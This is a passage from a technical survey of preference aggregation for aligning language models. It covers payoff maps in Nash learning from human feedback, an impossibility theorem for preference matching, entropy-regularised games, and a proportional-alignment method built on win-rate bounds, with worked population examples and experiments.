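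Group preference matching fails in Population 3 under every valid division, because the target always gives C at least 30% and Nash learning gives it 0%. It also fails in the uneven version of Population 2, where Nash learning does not match the target of 40% A, 35% B and 25% C.

Despite these failures, Nash learning is a strong choice for a developer who wants high average utility and has only comparisons to work with, because its distortion is low. For proportional output, Liu and colleagues suggest regularising the payoff so that the equilibrium reproduces the BT distribution whenever the population follows the BT model. Such a game could not also satisfy the strong Condorcet condition.

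## Changing the payoff of the game: what becomes possible and what does not

Nash learning pays each policy its win rate, but developers could choose a different payoff. Shi and colleagues study all games of the form

max over π of min over π′ of E[Ψ(P(y≻y′))],

where y comes from π, y′ comes from π′, and the *payoff map* Ψ turns a win rate into a payoff. Standard Nash learning is the case Ψ(t) = t. Many other maps keep its voting properties, but Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth map makes the equilibrium match a population's proportions. Their proof covers games without a KL penalty or an entropy term. With the right payoff, an entropy term makes matching possible again.

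### Conditions on the payoff

Some maps make the game different for the two players, so Shi and colleagues judge a game by the first player's policy, π. They assume no two responses are exactly tied.

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Condorcet consistency, and a mixed policy whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
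| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |

The second and third rows also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

The Condorcet condition requires a win to have at least as high a payoff as a tie, and a loss to have a lower payoff than a tie. If A is the Condorcet winner, always answering A guarantees a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2), whatever the opponent does. Any other policy gets less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent that always answers A, because it sometimes loses and never does better than tie. So always answering A is the only solution. The size of the payoffs doesn't otherwise matter, and Ψ need not be increasing, so a map that gives a higher payoff for a 51% win than for a 99% win can still meet the condition.

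When there is no Condorcet winner, the solution depends on how Ψ weighs wins against losses. Ψ(t) = log t meets the Condorcet condition but punishes losses more than it rewards wins. In Population 2's cycle, each response beats the next by two to one. If we add a response D that loses to A, B and C by 51 to 49, the solution is to always answer D, although a majority prefers each of the other responses to it. Against an even mix of A, B and C, each response in the cycle has an average payoff of −0.73, while D's is log 0.49, or −0.71, because all its contests are close and it avoids heavy losses. Shi and colleagues use this kind of population to show that a mixed policy requires the combined payoff of a win and the matching loss to be at least that of two ties.

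If the payoffs for win rates t and 1 − t add up to more than the payoff for two ties, as with Ψ(t) = t², the policy can leave the Smith set. Suppose there are two cycles like Population 2's, and each response in the top cycle beats each response in the bottom one by 51 to 49. Lopsided contests favour the first player on average, and they happen only within a cycle. The first player tries to be in the same cycle as its opponent, while the opponent tries to be in the other one, so both have to use both cycles. By direct calculation, the policy gives responses from the bottom cycle, which is outside the Smith set, 23% of the time.

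Under Smith consistency, the payoffs for a win and the matching loss cancel exactly, which rules out both problems. The game is then the same for both players, and the argument that ordinary Nash learning stays inside the Smith set still works.

Continuity at 1/2 matters because these counterexamples rely on narrow contests having almost the same payoff as ties. Shi and colleagues show that a map with only three values, one each for a loss, a tie and a win, is Smith consistent even if the penalty for a loss is five times the reward for a win. Such a map ignores the size of the majority, as Copeland RLHF does.

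### Two payoffs that pass

The raw win rate t is Smith consistent because t + (1 − t) = 1, which is twice the payoff for a tie, 1/2. The log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), is also Smith consistent because it is zero for a tie, negative for a loss, and only changes sign when the two responses are swapped. It is infinite when people are unanimous, so developers would have to cap it.

In a BT population, the log-odds payoff for y against y′ is r(y) − r(y′). Each player therefore does best by choosing the response with the highest score, whatever the other player chooses. RLHF without a penalty chooses the same response, so Shi and colleagues describe the log-odds game as a natural generalisation of RLHF to populations whose preferences no scores fit.

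The log-odds and raw win-rate payoffs both always give the Condorcet winner when there is one, so their results differ only when preferences form a cycle. In the uneven version of Population 2, the log-odds payoff gives A, B and C probabilities of 52%, 19% and 29%, close to the 50%, 20% and 30% from the raw win rate. Group preference matching requires the probabilities to equal the group sizes, which are 40%, 35% and 25%.

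No other Smith-consistent map that is continuous at 1/2 fixes this in general. With payoffs measured relative to the payoff for a tie, producing 40%, 35% and 25% would require the payoff for a 75% win to be 40/35, or about 1.14, times the payoff for a 60% win. If the two smaller groups swapped sizes, the ratio would have to be 35/25, or 1.4. One map can't meet both requirements, so no such game satisfies group preference matching in every population.

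### Errors in a learned preference model

In practice, payoffs come from a learned preference model, which only approximates people's win rates. Shi and colleagues point out that this approximation is itself a kind of payoff map, so their conditions show which errors matter. Nash learning stays Condorcet consistent if the model puts every pair on the correct side of 50% and gives each response 50% against itself. The errors can differ from pair to pair because the proof uses only the direction of each majority. But when the true split is 51-49, an error of two points can reverse the majority.

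Smith consistency also requires the two estimates for a pair to sum to 1. According to Shi and colleagues, several preference models in use don't guarantee this, including the one in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. For instance, a network that reads two responses in order might favour whichever comes first.

A small bias of this kind can reverse which response the solution favors. Suppose that 52% of people prefer A to B, and the model adds 3 points to the first response it reads. It then estimates A's win rate at 55% when A comes first, and B's at 51% when B comes first. If developers fix each response's win rate against itself at 50%, the solution gives A only 17% of the time and B 83%. If they add the 3 points to those comparisons too, the solution is always A, because adding the same amount to every payoff does not change the solution.

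Developers can remove the bias by running the model in both orders and averaging its estimate for A with 1 minus its estimate for B. In this example, 55% and 49% average to 52%, the correct value. Shi and colleagues propose designing preference models so that the two estimates always sum to 1.

### The impossibility theorem

Preference matching conflicts with the strong Condorcet condition in Population 1, so a payoff that meets the Condorcet condition cannot match preferences. The theorem shows that giving up Condorcet consistency isn't enough to make matching possible.

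Let π* be the target distribution over n responses, all with positive probability, and let α_ij be the first player's payoff when it gives response i and its opponent gives j. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoffs meet all of these conditions:

- A response earns the same constant C against itself, whatever the target and whatever n.
- For two different responses, α_ij = f(π_i*/π_j*), where f is one smooth function for all pairs.
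- The function f depends on neither the target nor n.
- For every target, the first player's only solution is π*.

In a Bradley-Terry (BT) population, π_i*/π_j* equals the odds that people prefer i to j, so any smooth map of win rates can be written as a function of this ratio. The ratio can be estimated from comparisons, but the individual probabilities cannot. Shi and colleagues give a payoff that would work if those probabilities were known: α_ij = π_i* + π_j*, minus 1 when i = j. Computing them requires summing exp(r) over every possible response.

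Requiring a unique solution excludes trivial games. If every payoff were the same, π* would be a solution, but so would every other policy.

Matching is easy if there are only two possible responses. Let the payoff be zero when both players give the same response, and otherwise the share of people who prefer the opponent's response. In Population 1, a policy that answers A with probability a has an expected payoff of 0.6(1 − a) against A and 0.4a against B. The lower of the two is highest at a = 0.6, which is the matching policy. The same rule fails with three responses. If the target is 50%, 33% and 17% (a ratio of 3 : 2 : 1), the solution is 57%, 37% and 6%.

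### How the proof works

The proof looks at what happens when the target changes slightly.

1. If π* is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every opposing response. Suppose the opponent never used one of its responses. Keeping the payoffs against the other n − 1 responses equal would impose n − 2 conditions on a policy with n − 1 free probabilities. That would leave room to adjust π* and get a second solution. So the opponent must use every response, which it does only if all of them are equally good for it.

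2. Take at least five responses, and move a little probability in the target from response l to response k. The payoffs against two other responses, j and m, must stay equal, so they must change by the same amount. With g(x) = f(x) + x f′(x), this means

   g(π_k*/π_j*) − g(π_l*/π_j*) = g(π_k*/π_m*) − g(π_l*/π_m*).

3. This holds for all values of π_k* and π_l* that leave room for the other responses, so g(x/π_j*) − g(x/π_m*) cannot depend on x. The only smooth functions with this property are g(x) = c log x + d. Since g is the derivative of x f(x), integrating gives

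   f(x) = c log x + c₁ + c₂/x.

4. With this f, the payoff of π* against response j is

   a constant − c log π_j* + (C − c₁ + (n − 1)c₂) π_j*.

It has to be the same for every j and every target, so c = 0 and c₁ = C + (n − 1)c₂. If c₂ is not zero, f depends on n. If c₂ is zero, every payoff equals C and every policy is a solution. Either way, one of the conditions fails.

The published proof eliminates the c log x term earlier, by letting a ratio go to zero. That step doesn't cover the log-odds payoff, which is infinite in that limit. Keeping the term until step 4 covers this payoff too, so the theorem still holds.

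Shi and colleagues leave open whether a map that is continuous but not smooth could achieve matching. Such a map cannot if the target is allowed to be uniform, because a uniform target makes every win rate 50%, so every payoff is Ψ(1/2) and every policy is a solution. The open question therefore concerns populations without ties.

### A payoff that depends on the number of responses

Allowing the payoffs to depend on n makes matching possible. Shi and colleagues give

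α_ij = −π_j*/π_i* + nδ_ij,

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same response and 0 otherwise. By step 4, this is the only form that works for five or more responses, apart from rescaling the payoffs or adding a constant. For Population 1, n = 2 and the payoffs to the first player are:

| | Opponent gives A | Opponent gives B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gives A | 1 | −2/3 |
| Policy gives B | −3/2 | 1 |

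A policy that answers A with probability a has an expected payoff of a − (3/2)(1 − a) against A and −(2/3)a + (1 − a) against B. Both are zero at a = 0.6. For any other a, one of these payoffs is negative, so 60-40 is the only solution.

The opponent's equilibrium policy is 40-60 rather than 60-40, because the opponent gets a higher payoff when its response differs from the first player's. Developers would therefore have to train two separate policies and keep the first. Standard Nash learning can train one policy against itself because its game is the same for both players.

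For text, the main difficulty is choosing n, because nobody knows how many responses there are to count, and the number depends on whether paraphrases and gibberish are included. A wrong value changes the policy. If developers set n to 100 when Population 1 has only two responses, the policy gives A 50.2% of the time instead of 60%.

The term nδ_ij would also be nearly impossible to learn by sampling. It matters only when both players produce exactly the same text, which almost never happens with long answers. With a huge n, training would therefore depend on a large bonus that the samples almost never include. Neither problem arises for a survey question with a fixed list of options, so the n-dependent payoff could work there.

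### Adding an entropy term

The theorem applies to games in which a policy's payoff is a plain average over the responses it gives. A KL penalty or an entropy term breaks this assumption because its value depends on the policy's whole distribution over responses. Shi and colleagues list games with such terms as an open question and suggest that regularisation may be crucial for matching.

Once the game has such a term, the size of the payoffs matters. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this for a restricted set of policies, using three responses with BT scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. A policy that gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third response averages 0.69, but by direct calculation it wins 50.5% of comparisons against the mixed policy. So the policy with the higher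 average score can have the lower win rate, even in a BT population.

With the log-odds payoff and an entropy term of weight 1 for each player, the objective in a BT population is

E[r(y)] − E[r(y′)] + H(π) − H(π′).

The terms with y and π don't involve the opponent, so the first player maximises E[r] + H(π), the objective of preference matching RLHF. Its unique optimum is the softmax of the scores, which for Population 1 is 60% A and 40% B. So the theorem does not extend to games with an entropy term.

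Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. They use a KL penalty of weight 1 for each player and show that the equilibrium is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) whenever the payoff separates into one term per player. A uniform reference model turns the KL penalty into an entropy term and gives the matching policy. With an ordinary reference model, the policy is biased in the same way as RLHF with β = 1. Koriyama and Liang present the result as a link between Nash learning and RLHF and don't discuss preference matching.

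### Why raw win rates do not match

Adding an entropy term of fixed weight doesn't produce matching when the payoff is the raw win rate. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the equilibrium condition for games with an entropy term of weight τ. For any two responses, the difference in their payoffs against the opponent's policy equals τ times the log of the ratio of their probabilities. This is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which responses with higher payoffs get more probability and every response gets some.

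In Population 1, A's payoff is 0.1 higher than B's whatever the opponent does, so 60-40 requires 0.1 = τ ln 1.5, or τ = 0.247. If people split 90-10, the difference is 0.4 and matching requires τ = 0.182. In general, if a share p of people prefer A, the weight has to be

τ = (p − 1/2) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

These weights follow arithmetically from the equilibrium condition. They approach 0.25 as the split becomes even, which fits Koriyama and Liang's observation that for small score gaps the win rate exceeds 50% by about a quarter of the gap. With τ = 0.25, the policy closely matches Population 1, giving A 59.9% of the time, but it turns a 90-10 split into 83-17.

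Among Smith-consistent payoffs, only log-odds lets weight 1 match every split between two responses. For these payoffs, the difference in payoff between the two responses is Ψ(p) − Ψ(1/2), which must equal ln(p/(1 − p)) for weight 1 to match the split.

Deployed versions of Nash learning use a KL penalty with an ordinary reference model. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* gives their solution as

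π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π)/β).

For Population 1 with an 80-20 reference and β = 0.1, the policy gives A 92% of the time, compared with 99.6% for RLHF. The minority does better because win rates vary much less than BT scores, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. But no β brings either this policy or RLHF's to 60-40.

### Populations that no scores fit

The log-odds game with entropy also gives an answer when the population is not BT-embeddable. The table shows directly calculated results.

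| Policy | Population 1 (A/B) | Uneven Population 2 (A/B/C) | Population 3 (A/B/C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-rate game, no entropy | 100/0 | 50/20/30 | 0/100/0 |
| Log-odds game, no entropy | 100/0 | 52/19/29 | 0/100/0 |
| Log-odds game, entropy weight 1 | 60/40 | 37.8/35.7/26.5 | 33/38/29 |
| First-choice shares | 60/40 | 40/35/25 | 45/10/45 |

In the uneven cycle, the entropy term brings the policy close to the first-choice shares and keeps them in the right order. A fitted reward model followed by a softmax puts B first, with 35% A, 38% B and 27% C. This is only one population, and the game is not guaranteed to match the shares as well in others.

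In Population 3, the result is almost the same as the reward model's, and both are far from the first-choice shares. Koriyama and Liang's theory explains the similarity. They measure how far payoffs are from separating into one term per player. When this distance is small, the game's solution is close to that of RLHF with a response's average log-odds as its score. For log-odds, the distance is at most the largest log of the product of the odds around any cycle of three responses. It is 0.2 for Population 3 and 2.1 for Population 2. A better payoff would not help in Population 3, because the win rates there don't determine the first-choice shares.

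The game has some advantages over preference matching RLHF. Like ordinary Nash learning, it does not depend on how often developers compare each pair, as long as they have enough data. Its solution is unique, as Halpern and colleagues note for Nash learning with a KL penalty, so with a uniform reference the game also satisfies preference equivalence when there are ties.

Removing a response also distorts the result less than it does under ordinary Nash learning. When C is removed in Population 2, the log-odds game with entropy gives A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time, which matches people's preferences between the two. Ordinary Nash learning would always give A.

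Removing C still changes the ratio of A to B, from 1 : 1 to 2 : 1. With raw win rates and an entropy weight of 0.25, removing C also changes the ratio, to about 1.9 : 1. Luce's axiom requires the ratio to stay fixed. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that Korkmaz proved independence of irrelevant alternatives for the KL-regularised equilibrium, but that result must use a weaker condition than Luce's axiom.

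### Using the entropy game for text

The log-odds game with a uniform reference has the same problem with gibberish as preference matching RLHF. Using raw win rates as the payoff instead of log-odds makes this worse, because two responses' win rates differ by at most 1. With τ = 0.25, the best answer can then be at most e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as any meaningless string. There are so many such strings that together they would still get most of the probability.

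Log-odds have no such limit, but they are harder to estimate when people nearly agree. If the win rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, the raw payoff barely changes, while the log-odds rise by 2.3. Azar and colleagues had earlier applied a payoff map to alignment without a game. Shi and colleagues mention that Azar's team found RLHF and DPO prone to overfitting and chose the raw win rate to avoid it. So developers who want proportional output would need log-odds, which are more sensitive to errors in sparse data.

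Koriyama and Liang also propose an alternative to the game. Their method starts with a response from the reference model and repeatedly replaces the current response x with a new response y, chosen with probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x. If U is the log-odds and the population follows the BT model, x cancels out, and a single step gives the same policy as the game. A uniform reference again produces matching, so the method still needs another way to exclude gibberish.

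## Inferring population shares from pairwise comparisons

No method that uses only win rates can determine population 3's first-choice shares, because other populations with different first choices have the same win rates. Such a method can still guarantee each group a fraction of its share. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and choose a policy that does reasonably well for all of those shares.

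### Groups defined by a favourite response

In this setting, each person has a strict ranking of M responses. Group i contains everyone who ranks response i first, and w_i is its share of the population. Members of a group can rank the other responses differently. The algorithm receives only the win rates, with no record of who made which comparison.

Kim and colleagues want a policy π to satisfy four axioms:

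- *Monotonicity*: if some people move a response up in their rankings and nothing else changes, its probability does not fall.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone ranks i above j, then π(i) ≥ π(j).
- *α-population-proportional alignment*: π(i) ≥ α · w_i for every response i, where α is above zero and can differ between populations.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: if group i misreports its rankings and everyone else is honest, the new policy gives response i at most γ₁w_i + γ₂.

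In both cases the paper works out, γ₁ and γ₂ sum to 1, so the last bound reaches 100% only for a group that makes up the whole population.

If α is 1, no response's probability can be below its first-choice share. The probabilities and the shares both sum to 1, so the policy has to equal the shares. A smaller α lets the policy differ from them. With α = 0.5, a policy for Population 1 can give A any probability from 30% to 80%.

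Even a uniform policy satisfies the third axiom, with α of at least 1/M, so the useful measure of a method is how large an α it achieves. RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning can't achieve any positive α, because they often give a single response and leave every other group's preferred response with zero probability.

The axiom depends only on first choices, so it does not protect a response that everyone ranks second. Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

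### How a win rate limits a group's size

Anyone who ranks A first prefers A to B, and also prefers A to C. A's supporters therefore count towards every one of its win rates, and their share cannot exceed the lowest of them. In general,

w_i ≤ u_i, where u_i = min over j ≠ i of P(i≻j).

In Population 3, A wins 45% of comparisons with B and 55% with C, so at most 45% of people rank A first. B wins 55% against both rivals and C wins 45% against both, so the upper bounds for A, B and C are 45%, 55% and 45%. The true shares are 45%, 10% and 45%. The bounds for A and C are exact, but B's is more than five times its true share because many people rank B second.

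With three responses, the win rates imply nothing about first choices beyond the bounds. Someone who prefers A to B but does not rank A first must have the ranking C≻A≻B, so that ranking's share is P(A≻B) − w_A. The other five rankings have similar formulas. If the proposed first-choice shares sum to 1 and respect the bounds, all six ranking shares are at least zero and describe a population with the given win rates. B's first-choice share in Population 3 could therefore be anything from 10% to 55%.

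With four or more responses, some shares within the bounds may not belong to any population of consistent rankings. Kim and colleagues show that all shares within the bounds are possible if people can have cyclic preferences among the responses below their favourite. They use the bounds anyway, because the exact set is hard to describe. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) suggests how hard, by showing that even with exact win rates for a single prompt, finding a mixture of rankings that reproduces them is NP-hard, meaning no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

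### From the bounds to a policy

The algorithm gives each response a probability proportional to its bound:

π(i) = u_i / (u_1 + … + u_M).

For Population 3, the bounds add up to 1.45, so the policy is 31% A, 38% B and 31% C. A and C each get 69% of their share.

In general, since w_i is at most u_i, every group gets at least 1/(u_1 + … + u_M) of its share. Developers can calculate this fraction from the win rates without knowing the shares.

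| Population | Bounds | Policy | First-choice shares | Guaranteed α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A/B) | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 | 1 |
| 2 (A/B/C) | one third each | one third each | one third each | 1 |
| Uneven version of 2 (A/B/C) | 40/35/25 | 40/35/25 | 40/35/25 | 1 |
| 3 (A/B/C) | 45/55/45 | 31/38/31 | 45/10/45 | 0.69 |
| Two phrasings (A/A′/B) | 50/50/40 | 35.7/35.7/28.6 | 30/30/40 | 0.71 |

When the bounds sum to 1, they leave only one possible set of shares, and the policy matches it. This always happens with two responses. It also happens in the uneven cycle, where Nash learning put B and C in the wrong order.

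The policy for Population 3 is close to the 33-38-29 split from a fitted reward model, but no method that uses only win rates can guarantee every group more than 69% of its share here. Any policy must give some response i a probability of at most u_i/1.45, since otherwise the probabilities would sum to more than 1. In some population with these win rates, a share of exactly u_i ranks that response first, so that group gets at most 69% of its share. In the earlier example with 55% B≻A≻C and 45% C≻A≻B, the policy gives B and C probabilities equal to 69% of their shares, and it gives A a probability of 31% although nobody ranks A first.

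Monotonicity follows because moving a response up can only raise its own bound and lower the bounds of other responses. Pareto efficiency holds in a stronger form than the axiom requires, because if everyone prefers i to j, u_j is zero and the policy never outputs j.

### More responses, weaker guarantees

With many responses, the bounds can sum to far more than 1. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about ranking language models by users' votes. Two populations compare six models, a to f, and have identical win rates. In the first, 60% of people like a best and 40% like f best. In the second, 50% like a best, 30% b and 20% c, and nobody likes f best.

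The bounds are 60% for a and 40% for each of the other five, which add up to 260%. Kim and colleagues' formula divides each bound by this total, so it assigns 23% to a and 15% to each of the others. In the first population, models b to e together get 62% of the probability, although none of them is anyone's favourite. The guaranteed α is only 0.38.

If every pair of M responses is evenly split, all the bounds are 50% and α is 2/M, the best that win rates allow. Kim and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people ranking 20 responses, with random differences in taste. The average guarantee was 0.34, which they compare with a baseline of 1/20 for a uniform policy. This comparison overstates their method's advantage, because the largest group averaged about 25% of the population, so a uniform policy would have given it about a fifth of its share.

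Paraphrases cause much the same problem as they do for a softmax. If A has ten equally popular phrasings in Population 1, each phrasing has a bound of 50% and B has one of 40%, so B's probability falls to 7%.

Labeling errors can also make the bound wrong. Suppose everyone prefers A to each of 19 other responses, but labelers pick the wrong response 10% of the time. A's recorded win rates are all 90%, so the bound on the share of people who rank it first is 90%, when the true share is 100%. The bound for each of the other responses is 10%, and the policy gives A a probability of only 32%. Ties cause a similar distortion when labelers have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when recorded disagreement comes from lasting differences between people and when it comes from judgments that a forced choice hides. Kim and colleagues' method assumes it comes from lasting differences.

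### What a group can gain by misreporting

A group gains nothing by lying about its favourite response, because ranking that response first keeps its bound as high as possible. But the group can try to lower the other responses' bounds by misreporting how it ranks them.

There is a limit to this. The other groups are still reporting honestly, so the bound for each of their favourites stays at or above that group's share. The other bounds therefore sum to at least 1 − w_i, which gives

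π′(i) ≤ u_i / (u_i + 1 − w_i) ≤ (1 + w_i)/2.

The second inequality shows that the method satisfies the fourth axiom with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2, so a group with 10% of the population can never push its favourite's probability above 55%. If u_i and w_i are both at most one half, the first inequality implies that the group also cannot give its favourite a majority of the probability.

The group can still gain a lot by misreporting. In Population 3, suppose the bloc that ranks A≻B≻C reports A≻C≻B instead. B's win rate against C falls from 55% to 10%, so B's bound falls to 10%. The bounds now sum to 1, and the policy becomes 45% A, 10% B and 45% C. A's share rises by 14 percentage points, and the new policy happens to match the true first-choice shares.

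C, which the bloc ranks last, also rises from 31% to 45%. Kim and colleagues measure a group's benefit only by the probability of its favourite, so they would count this lie as a success. Members who like B almost as much as A would probably be worse off.

Other methods can react much more strongly. In one of the paper's examples, 30% rank A≻B≻C, 45% rank B≻A≻C and 25% rank C≻A≻B. RLHF without a penalty always answers A, the Borda winner. If the second group reports B≻C≻A instead, RLHF always answers B, so B's share rises from 0% to 100%. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, it rises from 36% to 45%.

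Nash learning has a similar weakness, because a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose A, B and C are the favourites of 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of people, and each group is indifferent between the other two. If everyone reports truthfully, Nash learning always answers A. If C's supporters claim to prefer B to A, they create a cycle, and C's probability rises from 0% to 94%. Under the proportional formula, the same false claim raises it from 33% to 37%.

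Random dictatorship, which picks a random person's favourite, does better than all of these, with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0. However, it can lead to low average satisfaction. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that its distortion has no upper limit in a model where people have linear preferences over an AI system's effects.

### Moving towards the Condorcet winner

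Like preference matching, α-proportionality conflicts with always giving the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise with an adjustable parameter κ (β in the paper):

π(i) ∝ u_i · exp(κu_i).

At κ = 0, this is the original formula. As κ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest bound. A Condorcet winner always has the highest bound, because all of its win rates are above 50% and every other response has a win rate below 50% against it. In the limit, the policy therefore always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. Voting theorists call this limit the *minimax* or *maximin* rule.

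| κ | Probability of A in Population 1 | Probability of B in Population 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% |
| 1 | 65% | 40% |
| 10 | 92% | 62% |
| 50 | 99.997% | 99% |

At intermediate values, the order of the probabilities can contradict both majority preferences and first-choice counts. In another example from the paper, 30% rank A≻B≻C, 10% B≻C≻A, 30% C≻A≻B and 30% C≻B≻A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and is the first choice of three times as many people. But A loses to C by 70 to 30, so its bound is 30%, while B's is 40%. With κ = 0, the policy gives C 46%, B 31% and A 23%, and no finite κ gives A a higher probability than B.

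A large κ also brings back the incentive to misreport. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures how many extra honest copies of a voter would match the benefit of a lie. For the maximin rule with 10 options and 101 voters, the worst case is about 90 copies.

### The film experiment

Kim and colleagues first tested the method without a language model, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public data set of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and computed policies with their method, with RLHF and with Nash learning. They measured each policy's win rate against a uniformly random choice of film, its achieved α, and how much a group's favourite film gained on average when the group misreported its preferences.

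| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional formula, κ = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional formula, largest κ | 77.8% | 0 |
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |

At κ = 0, every group got at least about half of its share, but the win rate was 18 points lower. A group that misreported gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the formula with κ = 1.

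The 20 bounds averaged 18.9%, so they summed to 3.8, while the shares sum to 1. The bounds were therefore nearly four times the shares on average, although Kim and colleagues call them a meaningfully tight estimate. As a result, the guaranteed α was only about 0.26. The method did better than its guarantee because the real population was not the worst one compatible with the data.

### Training a language model

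To apply the formula to text, developers need to estimate each response's lowest win rate without comparing it with every other response. Kim and colleagues train a *selector*, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts the response's toughest rival, the one it is least likely to beat. For each recorded comparison, the loss penalises the selector for predicting that the losing response is the winner's toughest rival, with a correction for how often the losing response was sampled. The selector therefore learns to favour rivals that the given response seldom beats. In a second phase, they train the policy to match the probabilities implied by the estimated win rates. The same network can serve as both selector and policy, with separator tokens to distinguish the inputs. Both phases include a KL penalty to keep the network near the original model.

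They compared their method with DPO by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They left out Nash learning because it does not support training on a fixed data set. One test used ten versions of a question about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 10,000 comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. The other used the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca-GPT4 and a simulated population split into groups of 80% and 20%. In the expertise version, the groups wanted answers suited to a primary school pupil or a PhD student. In the style version, they wanted friendly or unfriendly answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and later classified the trained model's output. The win rates in this table are against the original model.

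| Test | Measure | κ = 0 | κ = 0.0001 | κ = 0.01 | κ = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 61.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Colours | α | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Expertise | α | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 84.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
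| Style | α | 0.501 | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

Kim and colleagues see a clear trade-off in the colour results. α fell as κ rose, which is consistent with the formula, but the formula cannot explain the size of the changes. Raising κ from 0 to 0.0001 changes the ratio between any two target probabilities by at most 0.01%, yet α fell by almost three quarters. Raising it from 0 to 1 changes a ratio by at most a factor of 2.7, yet α fell about three hundredfold. Something else in training must have caused most of the difference. Even the best α, 0.088, is below the minimum of 0.1 that a uniform policy would guarantee by giving each colour 10%.

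The Alpaca results are also far from what the theory predicts. With two groups, the formula should recover the 80-20 split exactly, giving an α of 1. If the minority is the underrepresented group, as the high win rates suggest, an α of 0.501 means that its style appeared 10% of the time, compared with 7.6% under DPO. In the expertise test, the minority's share was about 2.9%, compared with 2.6% under DPO.

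According to Kim and colleagues, noise in GPT-4.1's classifications obscured the effect of κ. Another possible cause is the correction for sampling, which used the original model's probabilities even though GPT-4.1 had written the Alpaca answers. Kim and colleagues call the experiments initial evidence that the method can scale. The film results support the formula, but the language-model results give little reason to think the training procedure reaches the solution the formula describes.

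### Comparison with group preference matching

Both criteria give each group influence in proportion to its size. When each person is treated as a separate group, group preference matching requires matching the first-choice shares, as does setting α to 1. Kim and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues proposed their criterion without an algorithm that satisfies it.

The α criterion is weaker because it accepts a fraction of each share and ignores preferences below first place. But it doesn't require choosing a division, since every person belongs to exactly one group, and it works when only win rates are available. The published definition of group preference matching is so loose that the policy for Population 3 satisfies it. A division that puts 93% of each large bloc together in one subgroup and leaves everyone else alone gives a target of 31% A, 38% B and 31% C.

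The policy also satisfies preference equivalence, because interchangeable responses have the same lowest win rate. It satisfies preference matching with two responses but not in general. If a BT population has a matching distribution in the ratio 3:2:1, the bounds are 60%, 40% and 25%, and the policy gives the responses probabilities of 48%, 32% and 20%, whereas preference matching requires about 50%, 33% and 17%.

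Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues instead use the same data to look for a small set of reward functions whose weighted votes reproduce the win rate of every pair, a property they call *pairwise calibration*. Developers can train one policy per reward function and sample the policies according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues accept that the real mix of preferences cannot be recovered, so they treat any calibrated set as sufficient.

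The first choices, though, depend on which set of reward functions training finds. In Population 3, three reward functions that rank the responses as the three real blocs do are perfectly calibrated, and sampling from policies that always give the top response yields 45% A, 10% B and 45% C. A set of two, B≻A≻C with weight 55% and C≻A≻B with weight 45%, is also perfectly calibrated, but it yields 55% B and 45% C and never gives A, which 45% of people rank first. Halpern and colleagues prefer small sets for practical reasons, which would favour the set of two. Kim and colleagues' policy gives A 31% of the time because it allows for both possibilities.

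More informative data would make this hedging unnecessary. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting preferences among three responses when developers can't observe how people differ. Developers could also ask each person for several comparisons. A knockout tournament finds someone's favourite among M responses in M − 1 comparisons, if they answer consistently. For leaderboards, Haghtalab and colleagues' method needs roughly k comparisons per user, ignoring logarithmic factors, to choose k models such that no large group would prefer the same excluded model to every chosen one. Developers would have to keep each person's answers together, but would not need to know the person's identity or group.

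## Training on the opinions of identified groups

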